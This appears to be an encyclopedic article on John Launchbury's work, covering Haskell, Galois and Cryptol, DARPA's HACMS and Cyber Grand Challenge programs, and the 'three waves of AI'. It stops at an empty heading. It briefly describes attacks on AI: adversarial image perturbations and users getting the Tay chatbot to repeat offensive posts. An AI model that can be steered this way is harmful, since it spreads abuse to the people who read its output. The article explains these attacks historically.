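# John Launchbury at Galois and DARPA, and the "three waves of AI"

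## From Haskell research to founding and leading Galois, to 2014

John Launchbury is an American and British computer scientist. He helped to design the programming language Haskell, founded the software company Galois in Portland, Oregon, in 1999, and in 2014 joined DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he later presented a widely circulated account of AI as three "waves". He has spent most of his career working on how to know that a piece of software will do what its makers intend, including in situations they never tried. People who want evidence that AI systems are safe face a harder version of this problem. Much of their evidence comes from testing systems on many inputs. Launchbury's field offers stronger evidence than testing does, but about a narrower class of systems.

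### Proof and functional programming

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for writing a specification of what a system must do and proving that the system does it. The specification for a sorting program might require that the output contain exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Formal verification means proving, usually with software tools, that the program meets its specification in every case the specification covers, not only in the cases someone has tested.

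Functional programs are easier to prove things about than programs in most other languages. In most languages, a program is a series of commands that change the contents of memory, so the same code can give different answers depending on what ran before it. Anyone reasoning about that code has to keep track of everything else that might have changed the memory. A functional program is instead a set of mathematical functions whose results depend only on their inputs, so one can replace an expression with its value anywhere, as in school algebra, without changing the answer.

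By 1987 researchers had more than a dozen similar lazy functional languages. Hudak, Hughes and colleagues (2007) recount in *A History of Haskell* that a meeting in Portland that September led to a committee to design a common one, and that the first Haskell report came out on 1 April 1990. Launchbury had earned a mathematics degree at Oxford in 1985 and then a doctorate at Glasgow, where he became a lecturer. DARPA (2022) lists him as a contributing designer of Haskell. The committee had also wanted a formal semantics for the language, an exact mathematical account of what its programs mean, but Hudak and colleagues concede that it never produced one. Launchbury's 1993 paper, *A Natural Semantics for Lazy Evaluation*, filled part of that gap.

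### Lazy evaluation, step by step

Haskell is "lazy", meaning that a program computes an expression only when it needs the value, then keeps the value in case it needs it again. This makes the program's results easy to reason about, but its running time and memory use hard to predict, because the order of computation has little to do with the order of the code. In *Deriving a lazy abstract machine*, Sestoft (1997) argued that an engineer should be able to estimate both.

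Launchbury's account has four rules and a heap, which is a table of names and the expressions they stand for. The notation Γ : e ⇓ Δ : v means that, starting from heap Γ, the expression e evaluates to the value v and leaves the heap Δ. One example is `let x = 2+3 in x+x`, which uses the extra rule for arithmetic from Sloane's (2014) lecture slides, *Launchbury's Natural Semantics for Lazy Evaluation*.

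1. The heap starts empty. The rule for `let` enters x ↦ 2+3, without doing the sum, and moves on to x+x.
2. Addition needs both of its operands, and the left-hand x comes first. The rule for variables takes the entry for x off the heap, works out 2+3, and puts back x ↦ 5.
3. For the right-hand x, the heap already holds 5. There is no sum left to do.
4. 5+5 gives 10, and the final heap is {x ↦ 5}.

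That makes two additions. Plain substitution would have turned the program into (2+3)+(2+3), which takes three. The saving is trivial here, but the expression behind x could take an hour to compute. Sestoft shows that under these rules no function argument is ever evaluated more than once. Taking the entry off the heap in step 2 matters too. In `let x = x in x`, evaluating x requires x again, but its entry is gone, so the evaluation stops, which is the right outcome for a circular definition.

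The rules also bring out costs that are easy to miss in the source code. This pair of programs follows the pattern of an example in Sloane's slides, with other names and numbers (λy marks a function of y):

```
let a = 4*5, g = λy.(let b = a*2 in b+y) in g 1 + g 7
let a = 4*5, g = (let b = a*2 in λy.b+y) in g 1 + g 7
```

Both return 88, but the upper one computes a*2 twice because each call of g creates a new b, while in the lower one both calls share a single b.

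Launchbury also offered a proof that the rules are correct, meaning that evaluation never changes what an expression stands for. About twenty years later, Breitner (2014), in *The Correctness of Launchbury's Natural Semantics for Lazy Evaluation*, checked the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs step by step, and found that it fails. To make the induction work, Launchbury had widened the theorem to cover any prior assignment of meanings to variables, and the wider theorem is false. The original definition merges the prior assignment with the heap, so if the assignment holds more information about x than the heap does, x no longer has the same meaning as its value. The theorem people cared about still holds, because no such assignment comes up when a complete program runs. Breitner repaired the proof in two ways, one by adding an explicit stack to the rules and the other by changing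 a single operator so that the heap's entry overwrites the earlier one.

By then several later papers had relied on the faulty proof. The converse, that every program with a meaning evaluates under the rules, had existed only as an outline until Breitner (2018) gave the first rigorous proof, again checked by machine, in *The adequacy of Launchbury's natural semantics for lazy evaluation*. The error is a little awkward for a champion of proof, but it is also a decent argument for doing proofs with software, since readers missed it in a good mathematician's pen-and-paper proof for two decades.

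### Memory that cannot leak

Some algorithms, including many that work on graphs or hash tables, depend on overwriting memory in place, which a purely functional language does not allow. Launchbury and his Glasgow colleague Simon Peyton Jones found a safe way to add it. They published the method first in *Lazy Functional State Threads* (1994) and then at length in *State in Haskell* (1995). By then Launchbury had moved to the Oregon Graduate Institute (OGI), a research-focused graduate school.

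Their scheme seals a stretch of memory-changing code inside a function called `runST`. The code inside can create variables, write to them and read them. When it finishes, `runST` hands back the result and discards the memory, and the rest of the program is none the wiser. The danger is that a computation might return one of its variables (in effect, a memory address) instead of an ordinary value, and that another computation might then use it:

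```
let v = runST (newVar True)
in  runST (readVar v)
```

Nothing fixes the order of reads in one sealed computation relative to writes in another. If one computation could read another's variables, a program's answer could depend on the order in which its parts ran, and programmers could no longer reason about it algebraically. Launchbury and Peyton Jones considered stamping every variable with the identity of the computation it belonged to and checking the stamp whenever the program used the variable. This would be slow and, worse, unreliable. They give an example of a program that passes the check until someone rewrites it in a form that should mean exactly the same thing.

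So they moved the check into the type system, the part of a language that lets a compiler confirm, before a program runs, that its pieces fit together. A sealed computation has the type `ST s a`, where `a` is the type of its result and `s` is a label for its private memory. Every variable it creates carries the same label. The function that does the sealing has this type:

```
runST :: ∀a. (∀s. ST s a) -> a
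```

The inner "for all s" requires a computation that works with any label. `readVar v` doesn't, because `v` already carries a particular label from elsewhere. `newVar True` is also invalid, because its result type mentions `s`, which has no meaning outside the inner brackets. The compiler therefore rejects the program for both reasons. A variable can still pass through another computation, provided nothing there reads or writes it.

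Moggi and Sabry called the idea "ingenious" in *Monadic encapsulation of effects*, but they thought the label ad hoc. They proposed a tidier construct and proved a type-safety result for the version of the scheme in which updates happen immediately. The original still lasted, and the documentation of Haskell's *Control.Monad.ST* library cites the 1994 paper as its source. The guarantee is modest, but it covers every program the compiler accepts, and programmers get it without writing a proof.

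### Why a company

The case for leaving the university came partly from a failure at OGI that McKinney (2011), then chief executive of Galois, described in written testimony to a congressional subcommittee. In the 1990s the US Air Force gave OGI a multi-million-dollar grant to improve the Air Force's message-handling software. The researchers delivered a working prototype, and in a controlled experiment engineers were more productive and made fewer errors with it than with the existing system. The Air Force never deployed it. Turning a prototype into a supported product was outside OGI's mission, and there was no company to take it on.

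Launchbury was meanwhile consulting for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government communications. He and his OGI colleagues showed that they could model a programmable cryptography chip mathematically. According to Galois, a government contact who had seen the results then asked for a language for specifying cryptographic algorithms. Launchbury hesitated because he had seen university groups pursue publications and a product at the same time and end up with "neither great research nor a good product". In 1999 he founded a company to do the work instead, and its first contract was to develop the language, Cryptol. The company is named after Évariste Galois, the French mathematician whose algebra underlies much of cryptography.

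Galois stayed small. Mark Tullsen, who joined in 2003, recalled in an interview with the company that it had fewer than 20 engineers and a "crazy mission of using Haskell to change the world". The NSA was a client from the start, and the Navy followed with a project on passing information between networks of different security levels. By 2011, according to McKinney, clients also included the Army, the Air Force, NASA, DARPA, the Department of Energy, Raytheon and General Dynamics, and the company had a staff of just over 30. Nearly 60% of the permanent technical staff had doctorates.

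The income came from research contracts, helping customers use the results, and licences. About 17% came through Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that funds research at small firms. McKinney was there to praise the programme, so she had little reason to understate its share. She also acknowledged an early setback, when Galois won a first small grant from the Air Force but kept to its original plan after the official in charge changed, and never received the follow-on money.

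### Cryptol

Cryptol is designed solely to describe a cryptographic algorithm so exactly that a computer can run the description and compare other versions with it. This comparison matters because the versions in use are fast programs or circuits full of shortcuts, where an error can go unnoticed for years.

Cryptol's first big use was on the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher the US government was choosing to replace one from the 1970s. In an account written long afterwards, Galois describes Cryptol as a key part of that decision. The timing leaves room for doubt, because the government announced its choice in October 2000, when Galois was about a year old. It is more plausible that Galois wrote the candidates out in Cryptol for government cryptographers to study than that the tool swayed the result.

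A toy property shows what such a language is for. The operation XOR, which Cryptol writes as `^`, compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Ciphers often mix a message x with a key k in this way, because a second XOR with the same key undoes the first. In Cryptol, for 128-bit values, the claim looks like this:

```
roundTrip : [128] -> [128] -> Bit
roundTrip x k = (x ^ k) ^ k == x
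```

With 8-bit values there are 256 messages and 256 keys, so a laptop can try all 65,536 pairs in an instant. For 128-bit values the number of pairs is 2^256, or roughly 10^77. A machine that had tried a billion billion pairs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36. Random testing does not help much either, because if an implementation failed on only one pair, say because someone had planted a fault there, a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it.

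A proof needs four cases. XOR treats each bit position separately, so it is enough to look at one bit of x and one bit of k:

| x | k | x ^ k | (x ^ k) ^ k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always equals the first, so the property holds at 128 bits or any other width. It does not guarantee secrecy, because it also holds when k is all zeros, and XOR with zeros leaves the message unchanged. Proving secrecy requires a specification of secrecy, which is much harder to write.

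Real ciphers do not divide so neatly into parts, so for those the tools rely on solvers, programs that search for an input that would make a logical formula false or prove that none exists. Launchbury explained to Galois that one can translate both a Cryptol specification and a hardware design into logic, then check whether the two are equal. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a later and more intricate family of algorithms, was too complex to compare all at once, so Galois had to prove that small parts matched, then the larger parts built from them. This work uncovered an exploitable arithmetic error in Bouncy Castle, a widely used Java cryptography library. To connect specifications with ordinary code, the company built a companion tool, the Software Analysis Workbench, which extracts mathematical models from programs in languages such as C and Java.

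Galois made Cryptol public in December 2008 and released a second version as open source in 2014. From 2015, Galois worked with Amazon Web Services to re-verify Amazon's cryptographic library each time the code changed. According to Launchbury, the process ran without human help 98% of the time. This addressed a long-standing complaint about formal verification, that a proof is out of date as soon as the code is edited.

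### Which posts, and when

Launchbury was not chief executive of Galois for the whole period from 2000 to 2014, although some biographical summaries say he was both chief executive and chief scientist throughout. McKinney testified as chief executive on 31 March 2011 and referred to Launchbury as "the founder and chief scientist". The U.S. House of Representatives' record of the hearing lists her as president and chief executive. A biography published by USENIX, a computing association, while Launchbury was at DARPA also gives his previous post as chief scientist. He was a finalist for a Portland business newspaper's Entrepreneur of the Year award in 2002, which is consistent with his running the company then but does not establish his title.

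He most likely led Galois in its early years, gave up the chief executive's job before March 2011, and stayed on as chief scientist. He held that post in July 2014, when he left to become a program manager at DARPA, an official who designs a research program and chooses which teams to fund.

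## Program manager and office director at DARPA, 2014 to 2017

### Two posts with different powers

Launchbury had already left Galois when he joined DARPA. The Portland Business Journal's *Defense department taps Portland security expert to help make computer systems safer* describes him as a research professor at Willamette University at the time. According to DARPA, he started as a program manager in July 2014 and was promoted to director of its Information Innovation Office (I2O) in September 2015. It is less clear when he left. He was still director on 21 February 2017, the date of the Pacific Council's *Cyber Threats are Among the Most Serious Facing the U.S* (2017), an account of a talk he gave. The Dayton Daily News' *New Dayton cyber-security firm celebrating new home* places his return to Galois some time after April, but Galois's announcement of his return doesn't give the month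 he left DARPA.

I2O was one of DARPA's six technical offices and worked mostly on software and algorithms, according to Federal Times' *What is the I2O and how does it fit in* (2015). A program manager there was responsible for particular programs. The director set the office's strategy, hired its staff, and worked with program managers to develop new programs and get finished work into use. Launchbury's credit for a program therefore depends on which post he held at the time and who started it.

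| Program | Aim | Launchbury's part |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS | Protect vehicles from hacking | Took over an existing program in 2014 |
| PROCEED | Compute on encrypted data | Took over an existing program in 2014 |
| Brandeis | Use data without exposing it | Program manager at its launch in 2015 |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Automate finding and fixing software flaws | Office director during the 2016 final |

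### HACMS

In his 2017 talk Launchbury complained that "for many years, we have been building vulnerable software on top of vulnerable software". The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) was an attempt to provide a sound foundation. DARPA ran the program from 2011 to 2016, and Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University, led it there. The fullest account is *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Richards also worked at DARPA, so this is the sponsor's own version.

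The program grew out of a worry that vehicles had become networks of computers. In 2011 researchers had shown that they could take over a car without touching it. One method used a song file that played normally on a PC but overflowed the memory of the car's CD player and let them run their own code.

The program's Air Team worked on two aircraft, an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. Every researcher in the program could experiment on the quadcopter, but only those with ties to Boeing could work on the helicopter. A "red team" of professional penetration testers played the attacker, with access to the design documents and all the source code. Physical attacks were not allowed, because the program was mainly concerned with remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once.

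The red team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious security flaws in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly it themselves. That surprised nobody, but Fisher recalled in *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the successful attack on the Little Bird surprised Boeing's engineers.

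The Air Team then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. Galois created two languages, Ivory and Tower, both embedded in Haskell. Ivory generates C code that cannot access memory outside the area set aside for it. Ivory is deliberately less expressive than C, but programmers get a guarantee in return, as they do with `runST`. Tower describes the tasks running on the aircraft and generates the code that connects them. Data61, an Australian research group, wrote a new operating system, and Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for reasoning about the whole design.

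After 16 months the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and nearly all its old functions. The team had proved three things about the whole system:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that work by overflowing or misusing memory fail.
- The aircraft drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

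The red team had another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in. A penetration tester at DARPA thought the drone was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". As an official, Launchbury can't take much credit for this result. The program had three 18-month phases and ended in 2016, so the first must have finished before he arrived.

The second phase, which most likely ended during his fourteen months as program manager, dealt with a more realistic case, in which verified software has to keep working alongside unverified software because designers can rarely replace everything on an aircraft. The team gave the quadcopter a second computer for missions and communications, and ran seL4 on it. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other software can access. Data61 had already proved it correct in Isabelle, the proof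 checker that Breitner later used on Launchbury's semantics. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and took two person-years to write, while its proof has about 480,000 lines and took eleven person-years.

seL4 split the mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran Linux and an unverified camera application. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way. This time the red team also started with administrator control of the Linux partition, so they could run whatever they liked on board. After six weeks, Fisher and colleagues report, they had neither broken in remotely nor escaped from the partition. In one test they attacked from on board the quadcopter while it was flying. They wrecked the camera application, and the aircraft flew on. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the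 helicopter handled.

In the third phase the team added a verified "geofence", a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor a camera that arrived already infected could make the Little Bird leave its zone. Fisher recalled that the red team also attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and repeatedly crashed the camera partition, which the system kept restarting. Fisher said the flight was mostly for show, because everyone in the program already knew it would be fine.

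The proofs still assumed that the hardware was correct. They did not prevent jamming, since the guarantee about messages begins only when a message arrives, and they offered little protection against someone with stolen credentials. Separating the partitions also worked so well partly because the helicopter didn't need its camera to fly. seL4 can stop a hijacked camera application from interfering with the flight software, but if the helicopter had steered by its camera, seL4 could not have detected a false picture, though the geofence would have limited the damage. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar (2016), carefully limited the claim in *Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs*, describing such devices to Congress as effectively "unhackable" only "for specified properties".

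Fisher and colleagues give a good example of how an assumption can fail. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output means the same as its input. Other researchers tested it with random programs and found bugs, some in a front end that the proof didn't cover and some in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the verified middle of the compiler had shown none of the errors they found in every other compiler they tested.

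The red team's failure is useful evidence because it tested the assumptions around the proofs. After the rebuild, the team could no longer break in within six weeks, even though it had followed the program throughout and knew the system well. Several years later DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON, and Fisher said nobody broke into it there either. Another team with more time, or with access to the hardware, might still succeed.

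Adoption has been slower. The program ran studies on ground robots, military trucks, ships' control systems, weapons and satellites, and its leaders hoped that the military would start requiring proofs from its suppliers. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, Congress instead directed the Defense Department to study the methods. One obstacle was a shortage of formal-methods experts. A 2006 estimate put their number worldwide below 5,000.

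### PROCEED and Brandeis

PROCEED, or Programming Computation on Encrypted Data, addressed a gap in ordinary encryption, which protects data in storage and in transit but has to be removed before a computer can work on the data. In a simple example of computing on hidden data, a client wants a server to add 20 and 22 without learning either number, so it adds a secret 500 to the first and a secret 300 to the second. The server adds 520 and 322 and returns 842, and the client subtracts 800 to get 42. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on hidden data, not only sums. Craig Gentry of IBM published the first such scheme in 2009, but it was far too slow to be practical. In AFCEA's *When Confidentiality and Security Collide*, Launchbury put the slowdown at about 100 trillion times. He said DARPA had aimed to cut that to a billion and reached about 100 million by the time the program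 ended in 2015. In Route Fifty's *Computing with encrypted data* (2017), David Archer of Galois described a drop from 12 orders of magnitude to six, while the starting point is nearly ten on DARPA's *PROCEED* page. The baselines clearly differ, but both men describe a million-fold gain. Both also thought the technique had become usable for a few specialised jobs. It was still far too slow for most purposes, since on Launchbury's figure one second of ordinary computing would take about three years.

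Brandeis is the program most clearly Launchbury's own. DARPA (2015) announced it on 11 March 2015, eight months after he arrived, and planned for it to run four and a half years. It is named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who had co-written an 1890 article on the right to privacy. At the time, people who wanted to share data safely could either remove names or trust the recipient to protect the data, and neither worked well. Birth date, zip code and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans, according to research that DARPA cited, and thieves had recently taken as many as 80 million social security numbers from a health insurer. Brandeis funded ways to get answers out of data without handing the data over, including cryptography like PROCEED's and differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to results to hide any one person's contribution.

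Launchbury gave AFCEA the example of the search for the Boston Marathon bombers. Police could send an encrypted "fingerprint" of a suspect's face to the public's phones, where software would compare it with stored photographs. If a photograph matched, the phone's owner could choose whether to share it. He admitted that the idea sounds at first like "privacy violations all over the place". The cryptography would keep innocent people's photographs private, but it does not settle who may order such a search or whom they may search for. In 2017 he told the Pacific Council that "we're really struggling" with the balance between private interests and public oversight.

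Brandeis was about halfway through when he left, so its results were still early. The best documented is Jana, a database service that keeps data encrypted, starting before it leaves its owner, and limits how much each query can reveal. Galois presented it at a conference in 2017.

### Galois as a contractor

Galois had contracts in all three of the programs that Launchbury managed. It supplied the Ivory and Tower languages for HACMS, and Launchbury and four co-authors wrote the 2014 paper describing them. Galois' *PROCEED* page lists the company as that program's research integrator. In December 2015, three months after Launchbury became director of the office, Galois announced $6.3 million for Jana under Brandeis (Galois, 2015). Galois also won $6.2 million for TAMBA, a project to measure how much private information a system leaks.

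Launchbury had left Galois by the time he joined DARPA. Neither the HACMS paper nor Galois' announcements of the two Brandeis awards mentions a recusal or any other arrangement for handling the conflict of interest.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

HACMS tried to build software without certain flaws, while the Cyber Grand Challenge was for the much larger body of software that already has them. Mike Walker, another DARPA program manager, launched the contest in 2013 and ran it, so Launchbury was connected to it as office director. The published remarks on the final are by Walker and Prabhakar, and no comment by Launchbury is known.

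More than 100 teams entered. In the qualifying round in June 2015, 28 teams' machines had 24 hours to examine 131 programs and found flaws in more than 99 of them, according to LegitBS (2016), the group that ran DEF CON's hacking contest for humans. Seven teams went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their machines received software that no one had analysed before and, without human intervention, had to find and patch the bugs hidden in their own copies while looking for ways to exploit their opponents'. Play lasted more than eight hours according to DARPA (2016), or almost ten according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

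Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize despite crashing more than halfway through (Zurier, 2016, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*). One of its methods was symbolic execution, which runs a program on an unknown x instead of a particular number and records what x would have to be to reach each part of the code. Suppose a program crashes only when 3x + 1 equals 3,001. If x is a 32-bit number, each random test has about one chance in four billion of triggering the crash, while a solver can get x = 1,000 directly from the equation.

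DEF CON's organisers invited Mayhem to play against humans the next day, and Walker said that any finish but last would be shocking. In the Department of Defense's news story on the final, he explained that the machines ran only on a very simple research operating system and used huge amounts of computing power on small example services. He said the bugs they found were impressive but less complex than those in real software.

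## The "three waves of AI" presentation, 2016 to 2017

Outside his own field, Launchbury is best known for a 15-minute video in which he divided AI into three waves. The first is handcrafted knowledge, where experts write rules for a computer to reason with. The second is statistical learning, where engineers train a system on large amounts of data. The third, contextual adaptation, was only beginning. Its systems would build models that explain the world.

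DARPA released the video in February 2017, and Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reposted the agency's description on 22 February. Vice's *This DARPA Video Targeting AI Hype Is Necessary Viewing* praised the video as "a rare clear-eyed look into the guts of AI". Launchbury also published the talk as an article through DARPA. The article describes the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in August 2016, as a success of "this year", so he probably wrote it in late 2016.

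### Who devised the scheme

The earliest dated public use of the three waves idea in the known records is by Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director and Launchbury's boss, though some biographical summaries credit Launchbury with defining the waves. On 2 May 2016 she told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that DARPA was making investments it hoped would "create that third wave of artificial intelligence". According to Route Fifty's *DARPA director clear-eyed and cautious on AI*, she wanted machines that build causal models and apply what they learn in one domain to another. One of her slides, according to Breaking Defense, showed a baby with a toothbrush and an AI system's caption describing a boy with a baseball bat, and the same caption appears in Launchbury's talk.

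Prabhakar's slides, *Powerful But Limited*, overlap even more. They have the same names for the waves, the same four-part scale of intelligence, the same desert races and a similar system that explains why a picture shows a cat. The National Academies scheduled the talk as a workshop keynote, but the slides are undated. Prabhakar mentions Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put online on 23 March 2016. Hoffman (2017), in *Arati Prabhakar An Overview of the DARPA Research Portfolio*, had called her DARPA's former director by 9 February 2017, so she must have made the slides between those dates.

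Launchbury was presenting the scheme himself by September 2016. That month, a co-founder of the machine-learning company Cogitai wrote in *Three Waves of AI* (2016) about hearing "a DARPA synthesis from John Launchbury" at a recent meeting. In October, the three waves appeared in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which set priorities for federal research. Launchbury was DARPA's member of the task force that produced the plan. It describes the third wave in nearly the same words as Prabhakar's slide, including the phrase "explanatory models for classes of real world phenomena".

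In Galois' *John Launchbury*, the notice for a talk he gave about eight years later, Launchbury wrote that he had already begun talking about three waves in 2015, partly to put his office's research portfolio into context. He probably devised the scheme, or at least contributed the most to it, since his office ran much of DARPA's AI research and an agency director often presents material that her staff have prepared. But the 2015 date comes from his own recollection, and the shared slides would look the same if Prabhakar or a colleague had written the first version. In any case, the opinions were DARPA's as well as his, since he spoke throughout of what "we" at the agency believed.

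### Four abilities

Launchbury defined artificial intelligence as "a programmed ability to process information", which would cover a pocket calculator. The scale he used to compare the waves is more informative. It has four abilities: perceiving the outside world, learning, abstracting (taking knowledge found at one level and applying it at another) and reasoning. His verdicts come to roughly this:

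| Ability | Handcrafted knowledge | Statistical learning | Contextual adaptation (hoped for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Poor | Strong | Strong |
| Learning | None | Strong | Strong |
| Abstracting | None | Little or none | Some |
| Reasoning | Strong, on narrow problems | Minimal | Strong |

Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017) treated the scale as DARPA's measure of how mature an AI system is. Launchbury gave no units or test for any of the four scores, so they are an expert's impressions.

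His example of the first wave was TurboTax, the American tax-filing program. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program works out what the rules imply for a particular person. It can interpret a W-2, the form on which an employer reports wages, but it cannot perceive much else and never learns. Launchbury insisted the approach was still useful, and cited the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge. His own field also belongs to the first wave, since a verification tool reasons exactly from a specification that people have written. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* later included HACMS in a timeline of DARPA's AI work.

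The categories are not clear-cut. Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI?* (2018) says the first wave "smooshes together a messy history of some very different approaches". The Cogitai co-founder, who liked the scheme, put hand-built probability models in the first wave. Those models were designed to handle uncertainty, but according to Prabhakar's slide, first-wave systems handle it badly. Her slide lists AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a second-wave system. But according to the national plan, AlphaGo combined deep learning with Monte Carlo search, a method from the 1980s for exploring possible moves. Looking ahead before choosing a move is at least a narrow kind of reasoning, so one of the most famous AI systems of the day didn't fit neatly into the second wave.

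The national plan dates the second wave from the 2000s, while DARPA (2018), which announced a funding campaign based on the three waves, dates it from the 1990s. The waves are more useful as a list of methods, which people can combine, than as a sequence of periods.

### The desert races

Launchbury used DARPA's races for driverless vehicles in the deserts of California and Nevada to show why the second wave was needed. In 2004 no vehicle got further than eight miles along the course of about 150 miles. In 2005 five finished. Launchbury said the vision systems of 2004 could not distinguish a shadow from a rock when there was a dark shape ahead, and that the big change was machine learning. According to Prabhakar's slide, the 2004 vehicles followed their GPS waypoints accurately but missed real obstacles or reacted to ones that did not exist, while in 2005 a probabilistic algorithm used large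 amounts of sensor data to learn the terrain and choose the best surface to drive on.

Rules handle the shadow poorly because they need a definite fact, such as "there is a rock ahead", and a camera supplies only patches of light and dark. A probabilistic system can weigh several uncertain signals and slow down when a rock is likely but not certain.

Still, the two races are a poor test of machine learning. The courses differed; the national-security site The Cipher Brief gives their lengths as 150 miles for the first and 130 for the second. The teams also had an extra year to fix everything else. The result fits Launchbury's explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning rather than from better sensors, sturdier vehicles and practice.

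### Stretching, squashing and folding

Launchbury begins his explanation of neural networks with the manifold hypothesis, the idea that data from the natural world clump together. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, or one point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. Photographs of one person's face occupy a thin, curved region of it, and photographs of somebody else's face occupy another. Recognising a face means separating these regions, which may be tangled together.

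A neural network does this in layers. Each layer is a set of simple calculations on the numbers from the layer before, and Launchbury called the network "spreadsheets on steroids". He said each layer stretches and squashes the space a little, until the regions are separated after perhaps twenty layers.

The smallest useful example needs only a line. Suppose that class A lies at −1 and +1 and class B at 0. One cut divides a line into a left part and a right part, and B has an A on either side, so no single cut can separate the classes. Stretching and squashing the line doesn't help, because 0 stays between −1 and +1 however much one does it. The line has to be folded. The function |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number, folds it at zero, and a network can build |x| from two standard units:

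|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

| x | Class | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both A points are now at 1 and B is at 0, so a cut at 0.5 separates them. Launchbury's phrase leaves out the fold that makes this separation possible.

Training determines where the folds go in a real network. It starts with random numbers in the calculations. The engineers run an example through the network, compare the output with the right answer, work backwards to see how each number contributed to the error, and adjust the numbers slightly. Launchbury spoke of repeating this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

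In the example, the folds are already in place and the network only has to learn two weights, a and b, in the formula a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x). The network should output 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The weights start at a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and each correction halves the error.

1. For x = +1 the output is 0.2, which is 0.8 too low and on the wrong side of the cut. Training raises a to 0.6.
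2. For x = −1 the output is 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. Training raises b to 0.8.
3. For x = 0 the output is 0 whatever the weights are, so nothing changes.

The cut at 0.5 now works for all three points, and further rounds would bring both weights closer to 1.

This explains well how a network sorts pictures, but it gives less support to Launchbury's further claim that such systems have only a minimal ability to reason, because the same units can do logic. If p and q are each 1 for true and 0 for false, then max(0, p + q − 1) is 1 only when both are true, and 1 − p turns true into false. Those two operations are enough to build any logical circuit. Launchbury was describing what the systems of the time could do, but "spreadsheets" could in principle reason, and the open question in 2017 was whether training on data would ever produce networks that did.

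### "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable"

That was Launchbury's summary of the second wave. A system that labels 98% of 10,000 pictures correctly has an excellent average but still gets 200 wrong, and the average doesn't show which ones. This is an obvious worry for someone from formal methods. His three examples show rather different weaknesses.

The baseball-bat caption is the simplest example, a mistake about an ordinary photograph. Prabhakar's slide credits it to Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei of Stanford. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2015) describes how they trained one network to turn a picture into numbers and another to turn the numbers into a sentence, word by word. The system correctly captioned a construction worker in an orange safety vest. Prabhakar objected more to the kind of error than to the number of errors, since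 the machines were wrong "in ways that no human would ever be wrong". One caption can't show how often such errors happen.

The panda is an adversarial example, an input deliberately and slightly altered so that an AI system misjudges it. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Their network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted every pixel value by a tiny fixed amount, up or down, depending on which would increase the network's error. The new picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

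Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. Take a simplified system that multiplies each of 150,000 image values by a weight of about 0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every value by 0.007 in the worst direction moves the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move it by about 0.03. Random testing would therefore almost never find the problem, for much the same reason that it would miss a fault planted in a cipher. But the panda example is evidence of what an attacker can do, and a system with this vulnerability might still rarely fail on pictures that nobody has tampered with.

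Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from conversations on Twitter, failed in a different way. Users bombarded it with offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Launchbury concluded that "skewed training data creates maladaptation". Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked. Journalists found at the time that some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, which involves no learning. The episode is therefore better evidence of the risk of releasing a chatbot to hostile users than of the effects of skewed training data.

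### What the third wave was supposed to do

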